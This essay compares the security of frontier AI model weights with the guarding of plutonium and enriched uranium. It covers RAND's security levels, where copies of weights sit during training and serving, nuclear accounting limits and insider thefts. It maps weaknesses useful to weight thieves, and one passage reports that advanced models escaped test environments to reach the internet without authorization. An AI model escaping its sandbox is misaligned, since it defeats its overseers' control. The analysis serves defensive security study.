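# Constant use of frontier model weights compared with vaulted storage of fissile material

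## Fissile material, model weights and the idea of keeping access small

Fissile material means plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training; together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. Anyone who steals either one gets something that took its owner years and a great deal of money to make.

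Nuclear operators guard against that theft largely by holding the material in few places and letting few people near it. Security specialists have urged AI companies to do much the same with the weights of their most capable models. This approach, called access minimization, protects something by limiting how many people come into contact with it, in how many places and how often. It may not work as well for weights, because plutonium keeps its military value while it lies untouched in a vault, but a commercial model's weights earn nothing unless a computer is running them.

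### Why a theft would matter

Producing fissile material is the hardest part of building a simple nuclear weapon. A state that wants highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235) must build and run an enrichment plant. For plutonium, it needs a reactor and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. These facilities are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. A thief needs none of them, and several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium are enough for one bomb. Missing material also stays dangerous, since plutonium-239, the main weapons isotope of plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Part 73 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which governs the guarding of nuclear material, is therefore meant to prevent theft and diversion (the misuse of material by people who lawfully hold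 it) as well as sabotage.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, makes the case for worrying about the weights of frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Training such a model takes computing power, data and research, and the weights hold the result of all three. The paper cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, or running a trained model to produce outputs, cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Those prices are dated, but theft is worthwhile because running a model costs so much less than training one. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

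A company that serves its own model can monitor customers' use and refuse some requests, but it can do neither to a thief with a private copy. In 2024 RAND was concerned mainly with future models, whose misuse in areas such as hacking or biotechnology might become a matter of national security. It also counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Guarding a copy of a model's weights is pointless once the company has published them, so the comparison with fissile material covers only weights that their owner keeps private.

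### What the nuclear rules require

The international reference text for governments is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Rev.5. The recommendations are not binding in themselves, but according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from the time of the previous edition, some bilateral agreements make them compulsory for material that one state supplies to another. A US export rule, reproduced on FindLaw, also requires recipient countries to provide protection at least comparable to the 2011 text. The next edition may borrow from other fields, since NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, has proposed measures for it, partly to keep pace with security practice outside the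 nuclear sector.

The American rules for sites with the largest quantities are much more detailed. One section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems*, sets the goals, and the next, *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures*, describes the measures for meeting them. Both date from 1979, though regulators have amended the second many times. The measures all limit contact with the material, and each depends in a different way on contact being uncommon.

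The first limit is on where an operator may store or process the material, which must be inside a "material access area", defined in the text FindLaw reproduces as a location within a vault or building whose roof, walls and floor each form a physical barrier. That area must be inside a larger protected area with a double perimeter, so anyone approaching the material must pass at least three barriers. Material that a thief could use directly in a bomb must go into a vault whenever nobody is processing it, unless it is in the form of alloy or reactor fuel. Storage is therefore the default. A vault is most useful for material that stays inside for months or years, because it protects material that workers take out every morning only overnight.

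Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only people whose duties require contact with the material, or with the equipment around it, may enter a material access area without an escort, and nobody may do unrelated work there. When an employee leaves the job, the operator changes every key, lock and combination to which that person had access. Operators must also keep current schedules of permitted activities and specify beforehand, for each removal of material, who may take it, how much, and when. This much checking is practicable where entries are few and predictable enough for a guard to compare each with a list, and where so few jobs require such contact that the rule excludes most of the workforce.

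The US version of the two-person rule requires at least two people to take part in any access to a material access area, so a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice. US operators also apply the principle outside the vault. Two people who have no access to the processing and storage areas scan and seal each drum of contaminated waste, and another pair certifies the contents of every outgoing shipment. Each contact takes up the time of at least two workers, which is manageable if contact is occasional but a burden if it is constant. The rule also requires contact to be slow enough for a second person to observe. One worker can follow what another is doing with a container, but it is harder to say what the second person would watch if a program were reading a file.

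Walls and locks, for their part, need not stop an attacker for good. They provide what the IAEA text calls access delay. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a set of workshop materials on the 2011 edition, reproduces the definition: the part of a protection system that lengthens the time an adversary needs to get in or out. A US vault has to withstand any single act of forced entry and hold up the removal of material until responders strong enough to defeat the attackers arrive. Stated as an inequality, the theft fails if

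delay after the first alarm > time the responders need to reach the thief.

To keep response times short, the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to have a tactical response team of at least five on site, with more armed staff according to local need, and to rehearse against mock attackers. The time attackers still need to complete a theft counts only after an alarm goes off, and here the rules depend most heavily on rooms being empty. Operators must lock every unoccupied material access area and fit it with alarms that go off when a person enters, leaves or moves about inside. (In processing areas, the alarms only need to cover the spot where the material lies.) An alarm that responds to any movement is useful only in a room that should be empty for long stretches. During a shift, operators must instead rely on continuous observation of the people inside and at least two armed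 guards at each entrance in use.

Guards also control exits. Each person leaving a material access area goes through at least two separate searches for hidden material, though the requirement is relaxed somewhere the area holds only alloyed or encapsulated forms. At least two people who don't have access to the area search outgoing vehicles, packages, tools and rubbish. These searches can work because physical material has to leave through a door, and little enough does so each day for people to check all of it.

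Operators store the material in sealed, tamper-indicating containers, which show visibly if someone has opened them. For a shipment, two people witness the weighing and a nondestructive assay (a measurement made without opening the container), and they check the seal against its record. One goal in the Code of Federal Regulations is that the operator should at all times know the identity, quantity, placement and movement of all the material in the area. Seals make that much easier, because once a container has been measured, an operator who finds its seal unbroken can take stock by counting. Every opening breaks the seal and requires a new measurement, and plants that process the material as powder, liquid or gas cannot count it this way at all. Counting detects theft because a stolen container is missing from the shelf, so it would not detect someone copying a file of model weights, which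 leaves the original in place.

### The same idea in AI security

RAND built its advice on interviews with 32 experts, among them national security officials and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and on a catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to armed break-in. It then sorted defences into five security levels, according to the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop:

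- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
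- SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the few operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

According to the 2024 paper, the last of these was out of reach at the time, and AI companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

Access minimization begins at SL2, where RAND advises companies to gather all copies of the weights into a limited number of systems that control and monitor access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other kinds of control. Its list of attacks shows why, since a company can defend its main systems thoroughly and still lose the weights through one forgotten copy on a weaker machine. Nuclear rules similarly confine material to a few access areas, but plutonium cannot be duplicated the way an engineer can copy weights to another machine for a test.

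The limit on how many people have access comes in at SL3, the first level meant to hold against insiders. RAND considers reducing the number of staff authorized to access the weights one critical component of that defence, though its experts disagreed sharply about how far the number has to fall. The reduction also helps against outsiders, because it leaves fewer accounts and laptops that they could take over to pass for an employee. RAND pairs it with software that lets authorized staff work with the weights at less risk of anyone copying them, which limits read access (the ability to see or copy the weights themselves) without stopping the work.

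Other nuclear security practices have close parallels at higher security levels. SL3 includes multiparty authorization for sensitive operations, and SL5 requires supervised access for everyone, which is effectively the two-person rule. A nuclear site has three barriers, while RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, although software layers and concrete walls aren't directly comparable. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, under rules strict enough to prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room, much like a vault with an exit search.

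However, RAND prescribes the isolated network for weights "except for production use", which means serving users, the work for which companies build these models. RAND wrote that more research was needed before anyone could meet the SL5 requirements for that work. It also noted that common uses of frontier models require the model to be online at nearly all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it from other systems.

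RAND considered the protection of weights in five environments, all of which involve using them. The first is training. The second is research, where staff work on large models after training, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose). The third is internal deployment, for the company's own use. The fourth is public API deployment, where customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface and receive the model's answers. The fifth is on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. In each environment, the weights have to be loaded on accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models. The access footprint, meaning the people, programs, machines and sites that can reach a copy, therefore exists for as long as the work goes on. A nuclear operator can end the shift, return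 the material to the vault, lock the door and switch on the motion alarm, but weights that are in use all day leave no period in which to lock them away.

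## The case that constant use defeats the vault model

Critics of the vault model point out that a frontier model exists in many copies at once and that making another is routine. A vault would suit the weights well enough if a company kept them in one file on one machine and seldom opened it, but this is hardly ever the case between the first day of training and the model's retirement. Most of the nuclear measures depend on contact with the material being rare, so critics argue that they fail when contact is continuous, however much a company spends on them.

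### Where the copies are

AI companies publish little about where they keep their weights, so this section illustrates the problem by following an imaginary model through its life. Suppose it has one trillion weights of two bytes each, which makes a 2-terabyte file. That fits RAND's description of frontier models in 2024 as reaching terabytes. The counts of copies below are calculated from assumed numbers like these, since no company has released real ones.

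Training spreads the weights over many accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). RAND estimated that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing, where a GPU-year is one GPU working for a year. Finishing a 5,000 GPU-year run in three months would take 20,000 GPUs, and companies have since built much larger clusters. Each machine holds a slice of the weights in its memory as plaintext (unencrypted) and exchanges results with the others after every step. The slice can be read by the training program, by any other software with enough privileges on the machine, such as drivers and monitoring tools, and by some of the engineers who keep the cluster running.

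With that many parts, something breaks often, so the training program regularly saves its state to a storage system. Each save, called a checkpoint, contains a complete copy of the model. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because common training methods keep two further running values for every weight. At four bytes for each of the three numbers, the imaginary model's checkpoint would take 12 terabytes, and hourly saves over three months would produce about 2,200 of them. The company would delete most but keep some to go back to if training went wrong. A checkpoint from the final week is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

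Evaluators load checkpoints onto other machines to measure progress during training, so copies leave the training cluster while the weights are still changing. Many tests also have the model write and run code, which puts unpredictable software close to the weights. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the limits of the nuclear analogy, carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, mentions recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had got out of their test environments and reached the internet without authorization. The essay mentions no theft of weights, and a model that reaches the internet has not necessarily reached its weights file. But these incidents suggest that test machines are less well isolated than their builders supposed.

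Fine-tuning moves the weights between machines more than any earlier stage. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One group of servers usually produces the answers and another adjusts the weights, so the first group needs a new copy after each adjustment. A thousand rounds with 50 answering servers would mean 50,000 transfers of the imaginary model inside the data centre, or 100,000 terabytes. Several teams may also fine-tune in different directions, each from its own copy. Researchers who study the model's internal workings need to see numbers inside it as well as its answers, so they need closer access to the weights than an ordinary user does.

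Before serving the model, engineers usually shrink it by storing each weight less precisely, a step known as quantization. A 2-terabyte file shrinks to 1 terabyte at one byte per weight and to 500 gigabytes at half a byte, often with only a modest loss of quality. The conversion program has to read every weight in plaintext and write out a complete new file, which is also what a thief's program would do. A company that uses more than one type of accelerator may need a separate version for each. Smaller versions also leave a thief with less data to transfer.

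The company's own staff often get the model before anyone else. When they ask it to write code or summarise a document, their requests must reach servers that hold a copy of the weights, so the internal network has a path to those servers even though the requests don't involve staff touching the weights. During this period the internal copies may be the most capable version of the model that exists.

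Serving a model to the public requires many copies of its weights. A server with eight accelerators of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the one-byte version and the working data for customers' requests. A company that served the model on 10,000 such accelerators would have 1,250 complete copies in memory. Servers load the weights again when they restart, when demand rises or when the company issues a new version. If each server did this once a day, a complete copy would leave storage every 69 seconds on average.

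RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, an online guide, calls deployed models prime targets because companies connect them to outside networks. Its weight controls for this stage include restricting access to authorized staff, keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypting them in storage and in transit. None of these controls protects the weights while an accelerator is computing with them, which on a busy server is nearly all day. Some newer chips can shield data during computation, though how well they do so is disputed.

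The model may also run in buildings that its developer does not own. OpenAI's September 2026 page on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, listed OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service as ways for customers to build on it. A model on a cloud company's platform normally runs in that company's data centres, on machines that the company supplies and its employees repair. Contracts and encryption can limit what those employees see, but the developer no longer decides alone who gets near the weights, and it has no say in cancelling a technician's access when he resigns. A nuclear operator that sent part of its plutonium to two other firms' sites would have less to guard at its own, whereas a developer that copies its weights to other firms' sites still has as many copies of its own to guard as before.

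### What happens to the nuclear measures

The US rules for fissile material were not written with model weights in mind, so any account of how constant use would affect each rule is an inference from the rules and from how computers run models.

A company could lock up an encrypted backup of its weights as securely as plutonium in a vault, but a thief would go for one of the other copies, each of which is the whole model. By contrast, a thief who steals 100 grams of plutonium has to repeat the theft dozens of times to collect enough for a bomb.

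If each copy had the same independent chance p of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one of N copies would be

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 1,250 copies and a chance of one in 10,000 per copy, the formula gives about 12 per cent. That figure is too high for identical servers, because their risks are not independent. They run the same software behind the same defences, and a company that closes a hole in one can close it in all of them. The true risk would lie between that of a single copy and the formula's result. Unusual copies, such as an old checkpoint, a test machine set up in a hurry, or a server in another company's data centre, add most to it.

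Nuclear operators must also specify beforehand who may remove material, how much and when. Requests for the weights arrive every 69 seconds, too often for a person to check each one against a list, so a program checks that the requesting server has the right credentials. An attacker who takes over that server also has its credentials. The list still keeps out strangers, but no guard is there to notice when an authorized person comes on the wrong day.

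The two-person rule has the same problem, since most loads happen with nobody present. A company can still require a second engineer to approve a change to the serving software or an unusual request for the weight file. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified files. This works for decisions that people make one at a time, but it does little about the automatic loads that make up nearly all contact with the weights, unless approving the software counts as approving everything it later does.

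Any movement in a locked vault is suspicious, so an alarm there can go off at all of it. Loading weights is normal, so an alarm on a server has to distinguish bad loads from good ones. The imaginary company's servers would load the weights about 456,000 times a year. A detector that wrongly flagged one load in a thousand would raise 456 false alarms a year, against perhaps one real theft or none. With more than one false alarm a day, guards would soon stop hurrying to respond.

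Constant use weakens access delay most, because a barrier slows legitimate users as well as thieves. In a nuclear plant, a door that takes ten minutes to open may delay a shift by ten minutes. A server reads the weights for every token it produces, perhaps fifty times a second for one customer's answer, so even a short pause at each reading would make the service unusable. The company could instead slow the loading of weights from storage, but this would also slow recovery from breakdowns. It could also cap outgoing data, which would delay only the thief if the company could set the cap low enough without disrupting its own business. RAND regards the size of the files as an advantage here, since more data takes longer to move.

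Even so, security measures must delay a thief long enough for responders to act, and responders can do less about a digital theft. Police can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but a thief who gets a complete copy of the weights out can duplicate it within hours, and seizing one of the duplicates then achieves nothing. Responders therefore have to stop the theft before the last piece of the file leaves.

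Staff also have to put up with the delays. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work at a startup. Fewer employers compete for a plutonium plant's workers, and none offers the same job without the searches.

A seal works only on an object that people leave alone. The nearest equivalent for a file is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. The hash changes if anyone alters the weights, but not if someone reads or copies them. During training there is no fixed file to fingerprint, because the weights change at every step. The company can log each reading instead, but an attacker who controls the machine that writes the log may be able to edit it, whereas a broken seal stays broken even if the attacker controls the building.

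Exit searches work at a nuclear site because so little leaves. A commercial model sends text to outside users all day, over a connection that has to stay open. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that there was not yet a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could exploit the connection to extract the weights. He contrasted this with cryptographic keys. Decades of trial and error have shown that a system can sign or decrypt with a key 100 million times without revealing it, but no comparable record exists for AI models.

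A model's ordinary answers also leak information about it. The same article describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its outputs, and notes OpenAI's suggestion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's o1 model. Researchers have also extracted chunks of one of OpenAI's models just by querying it through the API. Neither method is equal to stealing the weights, since distillation produces a different set of weights that behaves somewhat like the original, and a recovered chunk will not run by itself. But nuclear security has never had to deal with this kind of leak, because a power company gives away no plutonium when it sells electricity.

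Some nuclear security measures still work quite well when weights are in constant use. A company can cancel a departing employee's account in seconds, which is easier than changing every lock and combination. Fences and guards at a data centre still stop a stranger from walking in and pulling out drives, and encryption in storage makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key. These measures all deal with people and objects at the edge of the system, whereas constant use weakens security further inside, among authorized programs.

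### How many people believe it, and how firmly

Few people who write about securing weights accept the whole argument. RAND accepts the point about availability, but in 2024 it judged that weights were easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. Engineers and researchers of many kinds need to know the architecture, and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Most uses of the weights do not require full read access, so a company can put them behind an interface that resists copying. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 held senior posts at frontier AI companies, though RAND warned that the interviewees disagreed on some points and that not all of them supported every recommendation.

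Nevo is much more pessimistic about the connection to customers than about staff access. He doubts that anyone can safely connect a system holding valuable weights to the internet, but he told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs would not need direct read access to a full frontier model, and that the harshest rules would fall only on small groups. Specialists disagree about how small those groups could be.

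The *Foreign Affairs* essay also supports the case, though its subject is international control. It starts with the popularity of the nuclear comparison among AI executives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons, and Sam Altman of OpenAI often cites the IAEA when asked about regulation. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind went further and proposed an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips.

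According to Minval, the essay's main objection is that governments can track and account for nuclear materials far better than they can the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, while private firms with strong commercial motives are building AI for almost every part of the economy, faster than states can regulate it. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* ("The atomic bomb is not a model for governing AI"), the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's account of the essay, adds that models, unlike bomb materials, can be copied, transferred and adapted.

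That bears directly on seals and stocktaking, because an inspector who counts declared copies learns nothing about undeclared ones. It bears less on vaults and guards, since a company can protect its own model without accounting for every other model in the world. The essay also argues that admirers overrate the nuclear record. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built weapons when they were determined enough, and several other states gave up their programmes because of superpower pressure or cost. These cases are evidence about treaties, however, because a state that enriches its own uranium has not broken into anybody's vault. The physical protection of existing stocks could have worked perfectly in all of them.

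Other recent criticism of the analogy is similarly general. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its objection on AI being a general-purpose technology. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that for both AI and nuclear weapons, domestic governance is more urgent than building international frameworks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI.

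Rebecca Gibbons comes closest to addressing use in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026. She quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. As she describes it, the harm from a deployed model comes later, when individuals use it maliciously. An AI company's income depends on letting the public use its models, which a plutonium store never has to do with its plutonium.

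According to a harsher version of the argument, no company can expect to keep weights in daily use from a determined state for even two years, and the only sure defence is not to create them. The attacker in this case belongs to RAND's highest category, with roughly the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a single operation, up to $1 billion, and a state's power to intercept communications and give its agents legal cover. On this view, companies would also refuse the isolation and supplier checks that serious protection requires, install something weaker, and give it the same name.

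The prediction is the more convincing half. Cutting the servers off from outside networks would end the online service that pays for them, and RAND left production use out of its rule on isolated networks. The claim about two years is harder to assess. More hopeful people expect SL5 to have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of stopping a top-priority theft over the same period. Both figures are judgements, because no company has built a system to that standard and watched a state attack it.

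Unlike the milder version, the harsher one also assumes that anything that can use the weights can copy them. This is close to true on an ordinary server, because the program that answers customers can read the unencrypted weights. If hardware or software could allow use without copying, a thief could no longer get the file from most of the 1,250 servers, though it would be much harder to rule out the machines that train the model and convert it to smaller formats.

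## The case that nuclear material is also handled every day

Nuclear workers dissolve plutonium in acid, press it into fuel pellets and load warheads onto aircraft, and they have had to protect it throughout this work since the 1940s. The argument from constant use, which compares weights on a busy server with plutonium in a locked vault, does not account for this work. If nuclear workers have protected the material successfully, AI companies could copy the security of a processing plant and still limit access to a few people. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the material leaves storage and how well it has been protected outside it.

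### How much of the material moves

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates the world's stocks. IPFM, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), put them at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent fuel at the beginning of 2025. IPFM sorts the material by whether a state could put it into weapons, which is a different matter from how often anyone touches it. More detail comes from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of a yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, to which four IPFM researchers contributed an appendix on fissile material. Regrouped by use, and rounded, the figures look like this:

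| Material and purpose | Tonnes | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them | 1,100 | Warheads, weapon parts, storage |
| Highly enriched uranium for naval reactors (US and India) | 91 | Reserve for future fuel |
| Other highly enriched uranium | 50 | Research sites, fuel plants, stock awaiting dilution |
| Plutonium in weapons or available for them | 140 | Warheads, weapon parts, storage |
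| Other separated plutonium | 425 | Mostly storage, some in fuel plants |

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or with aircraft, some 5,700 were in central storage, and about 2,400 were retired and waiting for dismantlement. Governments keep the contents of warheads secret, but unofficial estimates often assume an average of 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in each. On that assumption, all the warheads contain about 350 tonnes. The deployed ones contain about 116 tonnes, which is 6 per cent of the world's stock. Most of the material in the two weapons rows would then be outside warheads, as parts or in store.

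The naval figure is mostly an American reserve of 84.7 tonnes for submarine and aircraft carrier reactors. The table excludes the uranium already in reactors at sea, because IPFM counts only unirradiated material. Crews use that fuel constantly for years without having access to it, because it is intensely radioactive and sealed inside the reactor.

Much of the plutonium that states declare as civilian rarely moves. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) put the total at about 379 tonnes, only 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. The United Kingdom holds 140.9 tonnes, a quarter of all the separated plutonium in the world, including 24.1 tonnes that belonged to other countries at the end of 2024. The British plutonium stays in storage, since the country's two large plants that separated plutonium closed in 2018 and 2022. Another 49.4 tonnes in the civil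 declarations is American, and most of it is believed to be still in weapon parts.

The reprocessing plants still running separate little plutonium each year compared with the world's stock. France's two plants at La Hague have a combined design capacity of 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so they could separate at most 20 tonnes a year, under 4 per cent of the world's stock, and plants often work far below capacity. Where a stock of highly enriched uranium is small, a larger share of it can be in working plants. The UK declared 501 kilograms of unirradiated civil highly enriched uranium, of which 438 were at fuel factories.

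Most fissile material does sit in storage, as the critics assume, but weight is a poor guide to risk. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A plant that separates 8 tonnes a year handles a thousand significant quantities.

### Bulk handling and the inventory difference

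The IAEA's safeguards glossary uses the term "bulk form" for the liquids, gases and powders that a plant has to measure because it cannot count them. The term also covers small pieces without individual labels, such as fuel pellets.

Three types of plant do most of the bulk handling. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the uranium-235. A fuel-fabrication plant presses powder into pellets and seals them in metal rods. A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and extracts the plutonium with solvents, usually producing a powder. Most civil enrichment plants make only low-enriched uranium, which a thief could not use in a bomb without enriching it further. The theft risk is therefore greatest at reprocessing plants and at factories that make fuel from plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

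The two-person rule and exit searches apply in these places as they do at vaults, and both work while people are handling the material. Plutonium dust is dangerous to breathe, so plant staff work through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box, which also makes the material harder to steal. Radiation detectors at the exits can pick up plutonium hidden on a person's body, though highly enriched uranium gives off a much weaker signal and is easier to shield.

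Behind these controls comes the accounting. At intervals, usually once a year for a full stocktake, the operator stops, cleans out the equipment and measures everything on site. The result is the inventory difference, which the IAEA calls material unaccounted for:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 in spent fuel and ships out 7,900. According to the books, 1,100 kilograms should remain. If staff measure only 1,040, the inventory difference is 60 kilograms. In a store of sealed items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. At a bulk plant, some difference is normal even without theft, partly because measurements are imperfect and some material, called hold-up, sticks to pipes, filters and the insides of equipment.

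The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives the expected uncertainty in material accounts for each type of plant, based on operating experience in the 1970s. The figure is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. These are standard deviations, so a well-run plant with honest operators would expect its accounts to be off by more than the stated amount, in either direction, in about one year in three.

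Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which has yet to start commercial operation, is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If that fuel is 1 per cent plutonium, the plant would process 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An ordinary uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity that inspectors want to detect.

The position is worse once the plant has to decide when to raise an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, it must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kilograms. To be 95 per cent sure of crossing that threshold, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, which gives

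3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg,

or 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nobody took anything.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in 1990, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho. The same formula gives that result for a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes, so the two calculations differ only in the amount of plutonium they assume. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked whether anything had improved in fifteen years. The IAEA was still using 1 per cent as the expected error, and it still does. However, it had stopped using a detection standard based on what measurements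 could achieve. Some people regarded this as a tightening of the rules, while Lyman suspected it was a way to hide how weak the measurements were.

He also collected actual cases of the problem. At a plutonium fuel factory at Tokaimura in Japan, powder clung to the insides of the sealed boxes, and by 1994 the inventory difference had grown to about 69 kilograms. The operator could measure the stuck powder without opening the boxes, but only with an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent. Even if all 69 kilograms were there, the measurement could be off by about 10 kilograms, more than one significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment then cost $100 million, and in late 1996 the operator announced that the difference was below 10 kilograms.

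One answer to Miller's calculation is to measure more often. A year's throughput of 8 tonnes is about 154 kilograms a week, and 1 per cent of that is only 1.5 kilograms. With a weekly balance, the detectable loss falls to about 5 kilograms, below the significant quantity. Miller found that weekly stocktaking could catch the sudden removal of 8 kilograms. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so under near-real-time accounting, operators estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs, and errors in those estimates offset some of the gain in accuracy. Frequent balances are also better at catching a thief who takes 8 kilograms at once than one who takes 20 grams every week.

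The British THORP plant at Sellafield shows both the weakness and some of the value of accounting for nuclear material in use. In 2001, staff of the plant's operator and of the European safeguards agency described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the measuring tanks later leaked, and for about eight months nobody noticed the growing loss. By the time the operator found the leak in 2005, 83 cubic metres of solution containing some 190 kilograms of plutonium had escaped from the pipework. The safeguards department spotted a problem before the safety instruments, several of which weren't working, revealed one. The plutonium had stayed inside the plant, on the floor of a sealed concrete cell.

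Containment and surveillance are the other part of the defence. Containment means walls, sealed cells and seals that leave material few ways out, and surveillance means cameras and monitors on those ways out. If a plant's operators know that nobody opened a cell all year, they have good reason to blame measurement error for an 80-kilogram discrepancy. This evidence is weaker where staff open boxes and containers as part of the job. It also serves two separate purposes. IAEA inspectors look for governments that divert their own material, while each state is responsible for protecting the material from employees. The operator's measurements can help with both.

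### Theft by people who work there

Between May and September 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research and production plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. He took it in more than twenty portions of some tens of grams each. The plant wrote off a small percentage of its uranium as unavoidable waste, which hid the thefts. Smirnov worked carefully enough to lose less than this allowance, took the difference home and kept it on his balcony. He hoped to sell it because inflation had eaten up his wages.

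The plant's gate checks and accounting records did not detect the thefts. Police arrested him at Podolsk railway station in October because he was with acquaintances whom they suspected of stealing batteries. He had stolen about 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over 5 per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium (25 kilograms of uranium-235). At that rate he would have needed several more years to collect enough for one bomb, so the quantity required gave the plant plenty of time to catch him.

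In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford place such cases in a wider pattern. They found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium whose circumstances are known. In the other thefts, someone removed bulk material without anyone noticing, which suggests that insiders were involved there too. It also suggests that the material came from processing sites, because a few grams of missing powder are harder to notice than a missing sealed container. Drawing on past failures, Bunn and Sagan advise managers not to assume that background checks will weed out the dishonest, that colleagues will report warning signs, that staff follow the security rules as written, or that insiders will not conspire with each other. If insiders do conspire, the two-person rule alone may not stop them.

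Only about twenty cases are known, many of them from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, when pay had collapsed and accounting was poor. They don't show that a well-run plant would lose material in the same way. The lack of known thefts at modern plants doesn't show that there have been none, either, since a material balance with an error of 80 kilograms cannot rule out the loss of 8 kilograms.

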